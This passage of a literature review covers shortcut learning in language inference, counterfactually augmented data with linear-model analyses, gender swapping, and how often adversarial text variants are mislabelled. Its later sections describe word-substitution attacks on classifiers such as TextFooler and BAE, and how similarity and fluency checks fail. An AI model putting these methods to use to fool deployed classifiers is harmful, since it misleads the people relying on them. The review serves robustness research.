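The training pairs may be part of the problem. Of 100 pairs checked, 94 had correct labels, but many of the entailed hypotheses nearly repeated the premise, and many contradictions contained a word with the opposite meaning. A model could use these patterns to predict the labels without learning the construction.

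Another long-standing difficulty is *monotonicity*, which concerns whether an inference still holds when a more general or more specific word replaces the original (*Cognitive Thermometers*, 2026). "Some dogs barked" entails "Some animals barked", but "no" reverses the direction, so "No animals barked" entails "No dogs barked". According to *Selection Shapes the Boundary* (2026), the reversal is common, since conditions and superlatives can also cause it.

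Ordinary fine-tuning can strengthen a related shortcut. General words tend to be more frequent than specific ones. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (Cheng, Wang and Steedman, 2025) found that verbs and similar words are usually more frequent in entailed hypotheses than in their premises. Language models used this pattern to answer, relied on it more after fine-tuning on inference data, and did poorly where it didn't hold. The pattern should fail in sentences with "no", among other places.

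*Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) reports that BERT and RoBERTa exceed 99% on several tests of negation and monotonicity after fine-tuning on those tests' training sets. These scores are little evidence that the models can handle other forms of negation. To improve negation more broadly, Tan and Blanco trained models on real Wikipedia sentences to predict whether the next sentence would contain a negation. On a separate question-answering test, BERT improved from 46.8% to 48.3% when the negations in the training data were single words such as "not", and to 50.1% when they were words like "uncomfortable". Both training sets were the same size. Variety may explain the difference, because "not" alone made up 42% of the single-word set, while no word exceeded about 10% of the other.

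Negation remains a problem for some recent commercial models. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then "What is not the capital of Spain?" When GPT-5.6 Luna had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one 52% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rate was 40%. Few people would ask the negated question, and some readers might take "not" for a mistake, so these rates probably overstate how much trouble negation causes in ordinary use.

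Yoon and colleagues then fine-tuned an open model, Gemma 3 12B, on negated questions with suitable answers. On new questions from the same source, it changed its answer 97% of the time, up from 58%, but it did so by relying on a few stock answers. The share of answers that differed from the most common one for their question type fell from 91% to 8%. A stock answer such as "Paris" is suitable when the question asks for a city that is not the capital of Spain, but not when it asks the same about France. When the stock answer was the one to avoid, the fine-tuned model changed its answer only 19% of the time, compared with 34% before training.

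A different training target avoided most of this. Instead of supplying a replacement answer, Yoon and colleagues exaggerated the effect that "not" already had on the model's scores for possible answers:

$$\text{target}=s_{\text{plain}}+\beta\,(s_{\text{negated}}-s_{\text{plain}}),\qquad \beta\geq 1.$$

If "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 4 on the plain question, and adding "not" changes the scores to 8 and 7, Madrid still ranks first. Doubling these changes (β = 2) gives target scores of 6 and 10, which put Paris first. The method uses the smallest β that puts another answer far enough ahead, and it requires a larger lead when the model was more confident in its original answer. After this training, Gemma changed its answer 97% of the time, while variety stayed at 87%. On five other sets of questions, the rate of changed answers rose from 47% to 85%. But when the answer to avoid was the one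 the model ranked highest, it changed its answer only 40% of the time.

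## Do edits that change the correct answer teach a model what the answer depends on?

*Counterfactually augmented data* pairs a seed example with a slightly edited version that has a different correct answer. Training on such pairs makes a model rely less on words that have nothing to do with the answer. In sentiment classification, it also improves accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of text. In natural language inference, the pairs have mostly helped no more than the same number of ordinary examples. The most likely reason is that editors change only some of the features that determine the answer, and a model trained on their edits can learn to ignore the rest.

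### Editing a review until its label changes

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to edit 2,500 IMDb film reviews. The workers had to make the opposite sentiment label correct, keep the review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. One edit turned "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" into "one of the wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Another changed "fantastic" to "supposed to be fantastic". The researchers inspected every edited review and rejected about 2%.

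Workers also edited sentence pairs from SNLI, changing only one sentence at a time. For the premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall", one worker changed the hypothesis "Students are indoors" to "Students are on the soccer field", which turns an entailment into a contradiction. Each original pair received four edits, one for each combination of sentence and new label. The final training set had about 1,700 original pairs and 6,600 edited ones. The whole study cost $10,778.

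This kind of editing can remove shortcuts that nobody has identified. A simple word-counting classifier trained on the original reviews treated "horror" as a sign of a bad film and "romantic" as a sign of a good one. A worker who turns a hostile review of a horror film into a favourable one has no reason to delete "horror". The word therefore appears in both the negative and the positive version, so it no longer predicts either label.

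The table shows BERT's accuracy, in percent, after training on equal amounts of data with and without edits.

| Test set | 3,400 original reviews | 1,700 originals and 1,700 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 90.2 | 88.5 |
| Edited film reviews | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Amazon product reviews | 80.0 | 85.1 |
| Twitter messages | 79.3 | 82.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 85.3 | 89.4 |

The nine-point gain on edited reviews is weak evidence, because the same pool of workers wrote the edits for training and testing. BERT also distinguished edited text from the originals with 77% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The gains of about four to five points on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp are stronger evidence, since nobody edited those texts.

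In natural language inference, the edits weakened a different shortcut. A model given only the hypothesis should do no better than guessing, but one trained on all of SNLI got 69% of its test pairs right, because the people who wrote the hypotheses favoured different words for different labels. Such a model got 60% when trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs, but 44% when trained on 8,300 pairs that included the edits. When workers edit only the premise, the same hypothesis appears with all three labels, so its wording predicts the label much less well.

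### The causal argument

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain the gains with a model that represents a text as two numbers. The first, x₁, determines the label, as the opinion in a review does. The second, x₂, which might be genre, has no effect on the label but tends to rise and fall with x₁ because they share a cause.

If a regression can measure x₁ exactly, it ignores x₂. A trained network never reads opinions perfectly, though, which has much the same effect as measuring x₁ with random error. Suppose the error has variance s, every other source of randomness has variance 1, and every effect has size 1. The regression then gives the two features the weights

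$$w_1=\frac{3}{3+2s},\qquad w_2=\frac{s}{3+2s}.$$

With s = 0, the weights on x₁ (opinion) and x₂ (genre) are 1 and 0. With s = 3, both are ⅓, so the model relies on genre as much as on opinion. Editing breaks the link between genre and label, because each value of x₂ now appears with both labels. The weight on x₂ then drops to zero, however badly the model measures x₁.

If the words that editors changed decide the answer, then replacing them with random words in the training set should reduce accuracy on unfamiliar text. Replacing the unedited words should do less harm, or even help. When Kaushik and colleagues replaced the edited words, the word-counting classifier's accuracy on Yelp fell by 28.7 points; when they replaced the unedited words, it rose by 1.5. BERT's accuracy fell by 31.4 points and 13.6 points, respectively. The edited words mattered more for both models, but BERT's smaller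 drop suggests that the unedited words also contained information that is useful on Yelp.

Human editing also beat the automatic methods of the time. BERT reached 62–78% accuracy on Amazon reviews when trained with the output of four programs that rewrite positive reviews as negative ones and vice versa. It reached 80% when trained on original reviews alone, and 83% with human edits.

### Against the same number of ordinary examples

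An edited example is useful only if it teaches more than a new example would. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 seed and edited pairs, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,700 seeds alone. They tested each version on MNLI. The combined seed and edited pairs led to better results than the seeds alone, but no better than the ordinary pairs.

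One cause may be a lack of variety. The set with edits contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set, because an edited pair repeats most of its seed. Editing doesn't save much money either. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work that found workers take about as long to edit an example as to write a new one.

Models trained on edited data did worse than models trained on either alternative on the negation challenge set mentioned earlier, where every hypothesis ends in "and false is not true". Huang and colleagues suspected that the edits had strengthened an existing link between negation words and the label "contradiction". Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, confirmed this by counting the labels of hypotheses that contain "no", "not" or "n't". Contradictions were already the majority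 of these in the seed pairs, and the edits increased their share. The increase is unsurprising, since inserting "not" is an easy way to contradict a sentence.

The stronger link lowered accuracy on real sentences too. On MNLI pairs whose hypothesis contains a negation but does not contradict the premise, accuracy was 63.3% after training on ordinary data and 55.7% after training on edited data. The edits also raised the share of entailments among pairs with high word overlap, which strengthened the shortcut that McCoy and colleagues had documented.

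Some comparisons on MNLI favour edited data. Joshi and He found that edits helped when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. BERT did about equally well with either kind of data (60.2% with edits, 59.7% without), while RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, did worse with edits (70.0% against 73.8%). Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, found that both models generally did better with edited data than with the same amount of ordinary data. They suggest that edits help more in sentiment classification because few features decide a review's label, so editors change most of them, whereas an inference can depend on many more.

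### When an edit leaves part of the answer alone

Joshi and He illustrate the problem with a premise about a lady whose two children are eating a pizza. The premise entails the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something". An editor can change the label from "entailment" to "contradiction" by replacing "eating" with "drinking" or "two" with "three". If every editor changes the verb, the number stays the same under both labels. A model trained on these pairs can then learn to treat the number as irrelevant, like the word "horror" in a film review.

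Editors rarely agree on what to change. In the film-review experiment, two workers edited each review, and the places they changed overlapped by only about 25%. Each edit therefore covers only some of the possible changes, and the dataset will cover the others only if editors make different choices.

#### The linear model

Joshi and He make this precise with a model in which the label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Each text has intended features x_r and shortcut features x_s, which are lists of numbers:

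$$x_r=y\mu_r+\text{noise},\qquad x_s=y\mu_s+\text{noise}.$$

The noise in each number has variance 1, and μ_r and μ_s set how strongly the two groups of features indicate the label. Let μ_r and μ_s both have length 1. The two groups then predict the label equally well in these data, so a linear model that minimises squared error gives them the weights μ_r/3 and μ_s/3. The ideal weights are μ_r/2 and 0.

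An optimal edit reverses the label and shifts all the intended features by −2yμ_r, to where the opposite class normally has them. It leaves the shortcut features, x_s, unchanged. Across seeds and edits together, x_s then predicts the correct label only half the time, so its weight falls to zero and the model learns the ideal weights.

Suppose the editors change only one part of the intended features, x₁, and leave the other part, x₂, alone. The weight on x₂ then falls to zero, for the same reason that the weight on the shortcut does. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the parts of μ_r that correspond to x₁ and x₂, and let a be the squared length of μ₁, which is the share of the intended signal that the editors change. The only remaining weights are those on x₁, which equal μ₁/(1 + a).

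How much harm does this do? Joshi and He measure error as the average squared difference between a model's output and the ideal model's output, on test data where the shortcut has become pure noise. Without augmentation the error is 1/6, or about 0.17. For incomplete edits, write u = μ₁·x₁ and v = μ₂·x₂. The averages needed are

$$\mathbb{E}[(u+v)^2]=2,\qquad \mathbb{E}[u^2]=a+a^2,\qquad \mathbb{E}[uv]=a(1-a),$$

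and the error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{u+v}{2}-\frac{u}{1+a}\right)^2\right]=\frac12+\frac{a}{1+a}-\frac{2a}{1+a}=\frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}.$$

If the edits cover a quarter of the signal (a = 0.25), the error is 0.30, nearly twice the error without augmentation. If they cover three quarters, it is 0.07. At a = 0.5, the error is the same with and without augmentation.

Joshi and He report a break-even point of 0.767, which is too high because of a mistake in their proof. The proof sets the average product of x₁ and x₂ to zero, as if the two parts were independent. They are independent only once the label is known, and both vary with the label, so the average product is μ₁μ₂ᵀ. Leaving it out changes the last term of the sum from 2a/(1 + a) to a, which makes incomplete edits look worse than they are. The conclusion still holds, but edits need to cover only half of the intended signal to be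 worthwhile, rather than three quarters.

Fan and colleagues, who call the effect "myopia", compare the direction of each model's weights with the ideal direction. With the same numbers, their formulas also give a break-even point of 0.5, as does comparing the models' accuracy. With a = 0.25, the model trained on incomplete edits would classify 69% of the test texts correctly, compared with 76% for the model without augmentation and 84% for the ideal model.

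These results assume that the shortcut becomes useless at test time. If it pointed to the wrong label as strongly as it once pointed to the right one, the model without augmentation would get 50% right, and the model trained on incomplete edits would get 69%. Incomplete edits therefore improve accuracy when a shortcut becomes strongly misleading, but reduce it when the shortcut merely stops predicting the label.

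#### Testing one kind of edit on another

To see whether real models behave this way, Joshi and He sorted the SNLI edits by type. They trained RoBERTa on 700 seed pairs and 700 edits of a single type, then tested it on each type separately. The baseline was trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test edits | Ordinary pairs | Trained on replaced words | Trained on insertions | Trained on replaced phrases |
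|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced words | 75.2 | 79.7 | 67.8 | 77.1 |
| Insertions | 74.9 | 68.6 | 79.3 | 76.4 |
| Replaced phrases | 76.8 | 71.5 | 70.5 | 75.3 |
| Changed numbers | 74.4 | 69.9 | 66.3 | 71.3 |
| Negation | 69.3 | 66.0 | 55.0 | 66.8 |
| Deletions | 65.8 | 61.8 | 69.8 | 70.2 |

Training on replaced words or on insertions raised accuracy on edits of the same type and mostly lowered it on others. The largest loss was on negation, where training on insertions gave 55.0% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for training on ordinary pairs. The size of that gap is uncertain because the negation test set has only 80 pairs. The gap narrowed to nine points when Joshi and He repeated the experiment with other samples of the data. The seven-point loss on replaced words was measured on a larger set of 406 pairs. Training on replaced phrases lowered accuracy less, probably because the category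 is broad and includes many of the other changes.

Variety helped. When Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 pairs but drew the edits from more types, accuracy on MNLI rose.

The losses also largely disappeared when edits were only 10% of a training set of 7,000 pairs. A model trained with insertions then got 77.3% on negation, the same as the baseline. In the linear model, this happens because the correlation between an untouched feature and the label is multiplied by 1 − 2q when a share q of the training examples are edits. The correlation falls to zero at q = 0.5, but the feature keeps 80% of it at q = 0.1. But the shortcut also keeps 80% of its correlation, so adding this few edits does little to remove it.

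A small share of edited examples can still help. Joshi and He replaced about 7% of the training examples in BoolQ, a collection of yes/no questions about short passages, with examples edited by swapping words. Accuracy rose by 1.7 to 11.8 points on all five types of edit they tested.

### Broader edits and automatic editors

If narrow edits are the problem, one remedy is to change how the model trains on them. Fan and colleagues found that RoBERTa, after training on edited reviews, misclassified sentences whose structure affects their meaning. It labeled "it's predictable, but it jumps through the expected hoops with style" as negative, apparently because it relied on "predictable" and ignored the contrast after "but". Editors mostly change words and keep the sentence structure, so training on their edits did little to make the model use structure.

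Fan and colleagues added two penalties to the training loss. One favours features that predict the label equally well in the originals and the edits. The other discourages differences within a pair that don't affect the model's answer. Average accuracy on unfamiliar text rose by 1.0 to 5.9 points. RoBERTa trained on program-generated edits gained the most, rising from 81.6% to 87.5%, but the same model reached 90.3% when trained on the unedited seed reviews alone.

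Another remedy is to allow larger edits. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on positive sentences and another on negative ones. To reverse a negative review, their program uses the positive copy to generate a sentence containing the review's topic words, such as "film" and "source material". The new sentence keeps the original's subject but can have a different structure.

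They compared these looser edits with older methods by adding 2,203 edits from each source to about 8,200 original sentences and training RoBERTa on the result. The table shows accuracy in percent, and the figures for their method come from the version that also keeps the neutral opening of the seed.

| Source of edits | Twitter | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 77.9 | 94.7 | 90.4 |
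| Program that swaps in antonyms | 77.6 | 94.2 | 91.0 |
| Looser edits by GPT-2 | 78.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 |
| Human edits | 80.3 | 94.5 | 91.9 |

The looser edits did slightly better than antonyms on every test and about as well as human edits on two of the three. All the gains over training without edits were small. Some similarity to the seed still mattered. When Howard and colleagues dropped the topic words and let GPT-2 write freely, accuracy fell on every test except ordinary film reviews.

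Surprisingly, these edits helped even though only about half of a sample of 50 had changed the sentiment as intended. The two copies of GPT-2 had learned from a separate collection of labelled film reviews, so their sentences may have passed on some of that information even when the edits failed. The antonym program failed more often. In one positive review, a customer wrote "Unfortunately I had to rent a Dreamcast" and couldn't wait to buy the game. The program changed "Unfortunately" to "Fortunately", which left the review positive.

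Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) built *Polyjuice*, a general-purpose sentence editor, by fine-tuning GPT-2 on pairs of related sentences. A user can choose the type of edit, such as negation or deletion, and where in the sentence to make it. They report that its varied edits improved both training and evaluation. But Polyjuice doesn't target a particular label, and 40–63% of its edits, depending on the task, leave the label unchanged, so someone has to label the results.

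Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023), in *People Make Better Edits*, compared human edits with edits by Polyjuice, ChatGPT and Flan-T5, an open model from Google, as training data for detecting sexism and hate speech. They assumed, without checking, that every edit had reversed the label. All the training sets were the same size. On test sets from other sources, human edits worked best for hate speech, ChatGPT's came a close second, and those by Polyjuice and Flan-T5 did poorly. For sexism, a mixture of human and automatic edits worked best.

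Many of the weaker editors' changes did not alter the correct label. Polyjuice changed "I do not like female engineering teachers" to "I do not like female managers teachers", which is no less sexist but entered the training set as harmless. ChatGPT rewrote the sentence to express no preference between female and male teachers, which does change the label. Sen and colleagues conclude that people still need to check the labels of automatic edits.

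The models that edit and classify text in these studies are small or old by 2026 standards. A current language model would probably reverse labels far more reliably, but its edits wouldn't necessarily be varied. Yoon and colleagues' 2026 experiment with negated questions is similar, since adding "not" is a small edit that changes the correct answer. Gemma 3 12B learned stock answers in that experiment, which shows that a much larger model can also learn a shortcut from edited data.

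### Swapping genders and names

Unlike edits that change the correct answer, the swapping of "he" and "she" mentioned earlier changes a feature that should not affect the answer and keeps the label, so that the model stops using the feature. The 2019 paper by Kaushik and colleagues describes an early version by Lu and colleagues, which turns "the doctor ran because he is late" into "the doctor ran because she is late".

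In Joshi and He's linear model, this is the better kind of edit. Adding a copy of every example with the shortcut reversed and the label unchanged brings the shortcut's weight to zero and leaves every intended feature at full strength. The edit changes none of the intended features, so it can't make any of them look irrelevant. But the developer has to know the shortcut in advance, whereas the people who edited film reviews never had to think about "horror".

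Swapping gendered words mechanically can produce sentences that nobody would write. Lu and colleagues' method leaves names alone, so "Mary ran because she is late" would become "Mary ran because he is late". Maudslay and colleagues later added a list of first names to exchange in pairs. English pronouns also don't match one to one, because "her" corresponds to "him" in "I saw her" but to "his" in "I read her book". In Spanish, changing "el médico cansado" to "la médica cansada" (the tired doctor) requires changing the article, the noun and the adjective. Zmigrod and colleagues built a statistical model of grammatical agreement to work out which words must change in languages such as Spanish and Hebrew.

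Swapping gendered words can produce sentences that are grammatical but unrealistic, as when "She is pregnant" becomes "He is pregnant". Swapping every gendered word treats all associations between gender and other words as shortcuts, although some are facts about the world. A few odd sentences probably do little harm to a classifier that only has to ignore gender, but they matter more for a model that learns to write from the same text.

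The one certain benefit of these edits is more balanced data. The film review experiment suggests that this balance also affects what simple models learn, because the word-counting classifier gave "horror" little weight once the word appeared equally with both labels. A larger network could still infer gender from names or other details that the swap left unchanged.

Language models can rewrite the rest of the sentence to fit the new gender or group. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) describes using Polyjuice this way to test whether a classifier treats groups alike. Polyjuice made 16 edits of each text, eight at positions the model selected and eight in place of the words that named a group, and a filter kept the best of the 16. Some edits contained leftover placeholder markers, which the researchers had to delete before people rated the sentences.

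## How often are generated variants wrong or unnatural, and can the bad ones be caught?

In the largest study of how people read altered texts, readers' labels differed from the expected ones 12.5% to 44.6% of the time, depending on the method used to alter the texts, compared with 11.2% for unaltered texts. Readers also suspected that most of the altered texts were produced by a computer. All the methods in that study search for variants that fool a classifier. This search tends to favour mislabelled variants, so edits made without it probably have lower error rates. Automatic checks catch some bad variants, but they accept some fluent texts with wrong labels and reject some unusual texts with correct ones. The most dependable check is to have people label a random sample without knowing which texts are real.

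### What readers make of altered texts

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined two programs that replace words with synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. TextFooler starts with the words that most affect the classifier, while GeneticAttack combines and mutates candidate texts over many rounds. According to a grammar checker, 38% of the programs' variants of film and business reviews contained new errors. Many were errors that people rarely make. For example, "a" appeared before a plural noun 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the variants, as in "a grates, lanky flick".

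The researchers also asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the 4 that the researchers considered the minimum for a valid variant.

They then made TextFooler stricter. Each new word had to score at least 0.9 for similarity to the old one, up from 0.5, and the whole text had to score at least 0.98. The grammar checker also had to find no new errors. The average rating for meaning rose to about 4, but the search's success rate on film-review sentences fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. Across five datasets, the drop was 71 to 88 percentage points. The word-similarity rule had the largest effect. Removing it raised the success rate on film reviews to 52.9%, whereas removing the grammar check raised it only to 11.6%.

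A strict threshold also rejects good variants, so this drop does not mean that over 70% of the original variants were bad. Requiring a variant to keep its meaning is also stricter than requiring it to keep its label. For example, changing "tedious" to "dreadful" in a film review slightly changes the meaning, but the review is still negative.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed 378 people original reviews and variants produced by nine word-replacement methods. They asked whether each text was positive or negative and whether a computer had altered it. Readers gave the expected label to 71.86% of the variants and 88.78% of the originals. They suspected that a computer had altered 60.3% of the variants and 21.4% of the originals.

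| Method | How it finds replacements | Expected label (%) | Suspected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | Masked language model | 55.4 | 50.6 |
| CLARE | Masked language model | 55.4 | 55.9 |
| PSO | Evolutionary search | 63.5 | 68.5 |
| BERTAttack | Masked language model | 71.1 | 63.9 |
| PWWS | One word at a time | 74.8 | 65.5 |
| FGA | Evolutionary search | 84.2 | 46.5 |
| TextFooler | One word at a time | 85.9 | 61.5 |
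| Kuleshov | One word at a time | 86.8 | 63.9 |
| IGA | Evolutionary search | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| Original texts | None | 88.8 | 21.4 |

For BAE and CLARE, the labels were barely better than guessing. Both fill blanks with a masked language model, which can replace praise with criticism. Yet readers suspected their output less often than that of most other methods, so a method can produce fairly natural sentences, many with the wrong label. Four methods, including TextFooler, had no significant label problem, although readers suspected about half or more of their output.

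Readers suspected 86.8% of the variants they rated "not clear" and 25.5% of those they rated "very clear". Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that grammar errors do not make a text more suspicious, but they probably read the answers backwards. Their questionnaire asked whether the text respects grammar rules, so "yes" means the reader found no errors. Readers suspected 44.6% of the variants with a "yes" and 73.0% of those with a "no", which suggests that errors do raise suspicion. The reversal would also explain why CLARE appears to have the most errors when people read its variants alone, but the fewest new errors when people compare them with the originals.

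How often people suspect that a text has been altered depends heavily on how researchers ask. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, collected 3,715 judgements of film-review sentences on a scale from 1 (certainly human) to 5 (certainly altered). Only 27% of the altered sentences scored 4 or 5, compared with 17% of the originals. If any score above 1 counts as suspicion, the figures are 71% and 61%. This second count seems to match Dyrmishi and colleagues' 60.3% for altered texts, but not their result for originals. The gap between the two groups is about 10 points by either count, compared with 39 points in the earlier study. One reason may be that Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately included as many heavily altered texts as lightly altered ones.

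People don't necessarily make better substitutions than programs. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, asked 43 crowd workers to fool a classifier by replacing individual words in film reviews without changing the sentiment. The workers fooled it on 49% of the reviews, but other readers judged that only 58% of these successes had kept the original sentiment. For four programs, between 82% and 93% of successes had kept it.

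BAE kept the sentiment in 82% of its successes in Mozes and colleagues' study but in only 55.4% of its variants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study. Text length may explain much of the difference, because the first study used full reviews and the second used texts of at most 50 words. In one full review, TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest" in the phrase "one of the dullest movies", and readers still rated the review very negative, presumably because of the rest of it. Mozes and colleagues also averaged several readers' ratings for each text, which reduces the effect of individual readers' mistakes.

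### Why a search collects mislabelled variants

As noted earlier, a search for a classifier's mistakes also collects edits that changed the correct answer. A simple formula shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that an edit changes the correct answer with probability v, that the classifier notices such changes with probability d, and that it wrongly changes its answer after a harmless edit with probability e. The share of the search's "successes" that have a wrong label is then

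$$\frac{vd}{vd+(1-v)e}.$$

If v is 2%, d is 90% and e is 10%, about 16% of the successes are mislabelled, eight times the rate among all edits. If a better classifier lowers e to 1%, the mislabelled share rises to 65%.

Mozes and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Readers found that 86% of GeneticAttack's successful variants kept their sentiment, compared with 98% of its unsuccessful ones. For BAE, the figures were 82% and 97%. The unsuccessful variants kept their sentiment more often even though the programs had changed about twice as many of their words. Methods such as back-translation or random synonym replacement probably produce label errors less often than these studies found, because they do not select variants for their effect on a classifier.

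### The 90% figure from Adversarial GLUE

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built a robustness test from five tasks in GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. They report that around 90% of the variants from existing methods either changed the meaning or misled human readers. Their *filter rate*, the share of successful variants they discarded, was above 85% for most methods, but most of the discarded variants were removed before any person read them.

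Wang and colleagues made each variant to fool one of three models and kept it only if it also fooled the other two. They then dropped variants in which more than 15% of the words had changed. Five people labelled each remaining variant, which stayed in the test if at least four of them agreed on the original label. The table shows the outcomes per 100 variants from the word-level methods, rounded to whole numbers.

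| Task | Did not fool the other models | Too many changed words | Readers disagreed | Readers agreed on another label | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 62 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 10 |
| MNLI | 41 | 39 | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| RTE (inference) | 56 | 21 | 7 | 6 | 10 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 64 | 19 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 51 | 34 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

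The automatic steps removed 77% to 85% of the variants. A variant that fools BERT but not RoBERTa may be perfectly valid, so its removal is not evidence that its label is wrong. Readers then rejected 53% to 71% of the variants that reached them. In 18% to 31% of cases, they agreed on a different label, which is the clearest sign that the original label was wrong.

These percentages don't describe word replacement in general, because people read only variants that had fooled three models, and such variants are more likely to have wrong labels. The rule for keeping a variant would also exclude some unaltered data. When Wang and colleagues gave qualified workers 100 unaltered MNLI pairs, the majority vote differed from the official label 15% of the time.

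How often readers rejected variants depended heavily on the type of edit. On film-review sentences, they rejected 63% of TextFooler variants but only 22% of those from TextBugger, which mainly adds typos. A reader can easily recover "bubble up" from "bybble up", but can't infer the original word from a badly chosen synonym.

### What wrong labels do to training

In *FlipDA*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2021) studied how wrong labels do harm when there is very little training data. They used RTE, an inference dataset with the labels "entailment" and "not entailment". One pair had a premise about "this case of rabies in western Newfoundland" and the hypothesis "A case of rabies was confirmed". Easy Data Augmentation deleted "rabies" from the premise but kept the label "entailment".

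They identified the faulty variants by hand, then trained two models on three versions of the augmented data. In one version they kept the faulty variants unchanged, in another they replaced them with the original examples, and in the last they corrected the variants' labels. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Training data | ALBERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 61.40 | 81.95 |
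| Augmented, faulty labels left in | 58.33 | 77.38 |
| Faulty variants replaced with originals | 59.39 | 80.75 |
| Faulty labels corrected | 61.07 | 83.39 |

Replacing the faulty variants with repeated originals recovered about a third of ALBERT's loss and three quarters of DeBERTa's. Correcting their labels instead recovered most of ALBERT's loss and raised DeBERTa above its score without augmentation. A model may learn more from a corrected variant than from a repeated original because the variant shows how a small edit can change the answer, as in counterfactually augmented data. In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues wrote variants of RTE examples themselves. Variants with a changed label raised accuracy from 68.1% to 76.1%, while variants that kept the label resulted in 67.6%.

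The experiment with faulty labels covers only one task, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their corrections were partly subjective. For example, they chose the label "not entailment" for sentences too garbled to understand. The experiment still suggests that wrong labels, and not just awkward wording, caused much of the damage.

With more training data, the effect may be much smaller. Morris and colleagues trained BERT on 9,595 film-review sentences plus either 7,382 variants from the original TextFooler or 825 from their stricter version. The first set slightly lowered accuracy and the second slightly raised it. But the first set was about nine times as large, so the experiment does not show whether the quality or the number of variants caused the difference. Neither set made BERT noticeably harder to fool.

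### What automatic checks miss

The most common check that a variant keeps the original's meaning turns both texts into lists of numbers, measures how similar the lists are, and accepts the variant if the score exceeds a threshold. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) shows how this check can fail. The premise "Two bearded men sit side by side" entails the hypothesis "Two men are sitting down". A program changed the hypothesis to "Two women are standing down", and an inference model correctly changed its answer to "contradiction". But the similarity score was 0.93, high enough that many attack programs would treat the two hypotheses as equivalent and record the model's correct answer as an error. Morris calls this a *second-order adversarial example* because it fools the checker instead of the model under test.

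To estimate how common the problem is, Morris ran two searches at a range of thresholds, one that replaced words with synonyms to fool a classifier and one that replaced three words with antonyms while trying to keep the similarity score high. The synonym search succeeded more than twice as often, which Morris takes as a sign that most reported errors are real. This is only indirect evidence, because the antonym search does not count synonyms that accidentally change the meaning, such as "grotesque" for "fantastic".

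A single threshold also doesn't suit texts of different lengths. Morris notes that changing one word affects the similarity score less in a longer text, so a threshold that works for sentences may be too lenient for full reviews. The scoring model matters too. In all nine of Morris's tests, BERTScore was worse than an older model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, at separating valid variants from invalid ones, even though its scores match human ratings of translation quality well.

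Fluency checks use a language model to estimate how likely the words are. Morris's searches rejected any replacement that was less than about a seventh as likely as the original word according to GPT-2. "Two women are standing down" also passed this check, because fluency scores don't take the label into account. The scores are also higher for common words, so a fluency check can reject a correctly labelled variant that adds the rare word "thespians" to the training data.

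Grammar checkers miss many of the errors that readers notice. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, a grammar checker found errors in 17.7% of the variants, while readers who also saw the originals said the edits had added errors to 40.6%. Similarity scores are little help in judging naturalness either. Tonni and colleagues compared 11 such scores with readers' suspicion and found correlations between −0.14 and 0.02, where 0 means no linear relationship.

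Researchers increasingly use large language models to judge variants. *LBA* (2026), which introduces a method for altering text with few queries to the target model, used GPT-4o to compare its variants with those of four older methods. GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of the original film reviews correctly. For the altered reviews, the five methods scored between 61% and 66% on keeping the meaning, and between 28% and 38% on fluency. These scores are useful for ranking methods, but the altered words may also mislead GPT-4o. When its label for a variant differs from the original's, the original label may no longer be correct for the variant, or GPT-4o may have made the same mistake as the classifier.

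The texts a language model rates as suspicious may also differ from those people find odd. Tonni and colleagues gave GPT-4 three example sentences, each with a score and an explanation, and asked it to rate how suspicious others were. Its ratings helped to predict people's ratings when combined with other information, but on their own they were better at detecting altered text than at matching human opinion. Tonni and colleagues also used a predictor trained on human ratings to make TextFooler avoid suspicious wording, and readers preferred the new version in 18 of 23 pairs. This result is promising, but the sample was very small and consisted of texts on which TextFooler had done badly.

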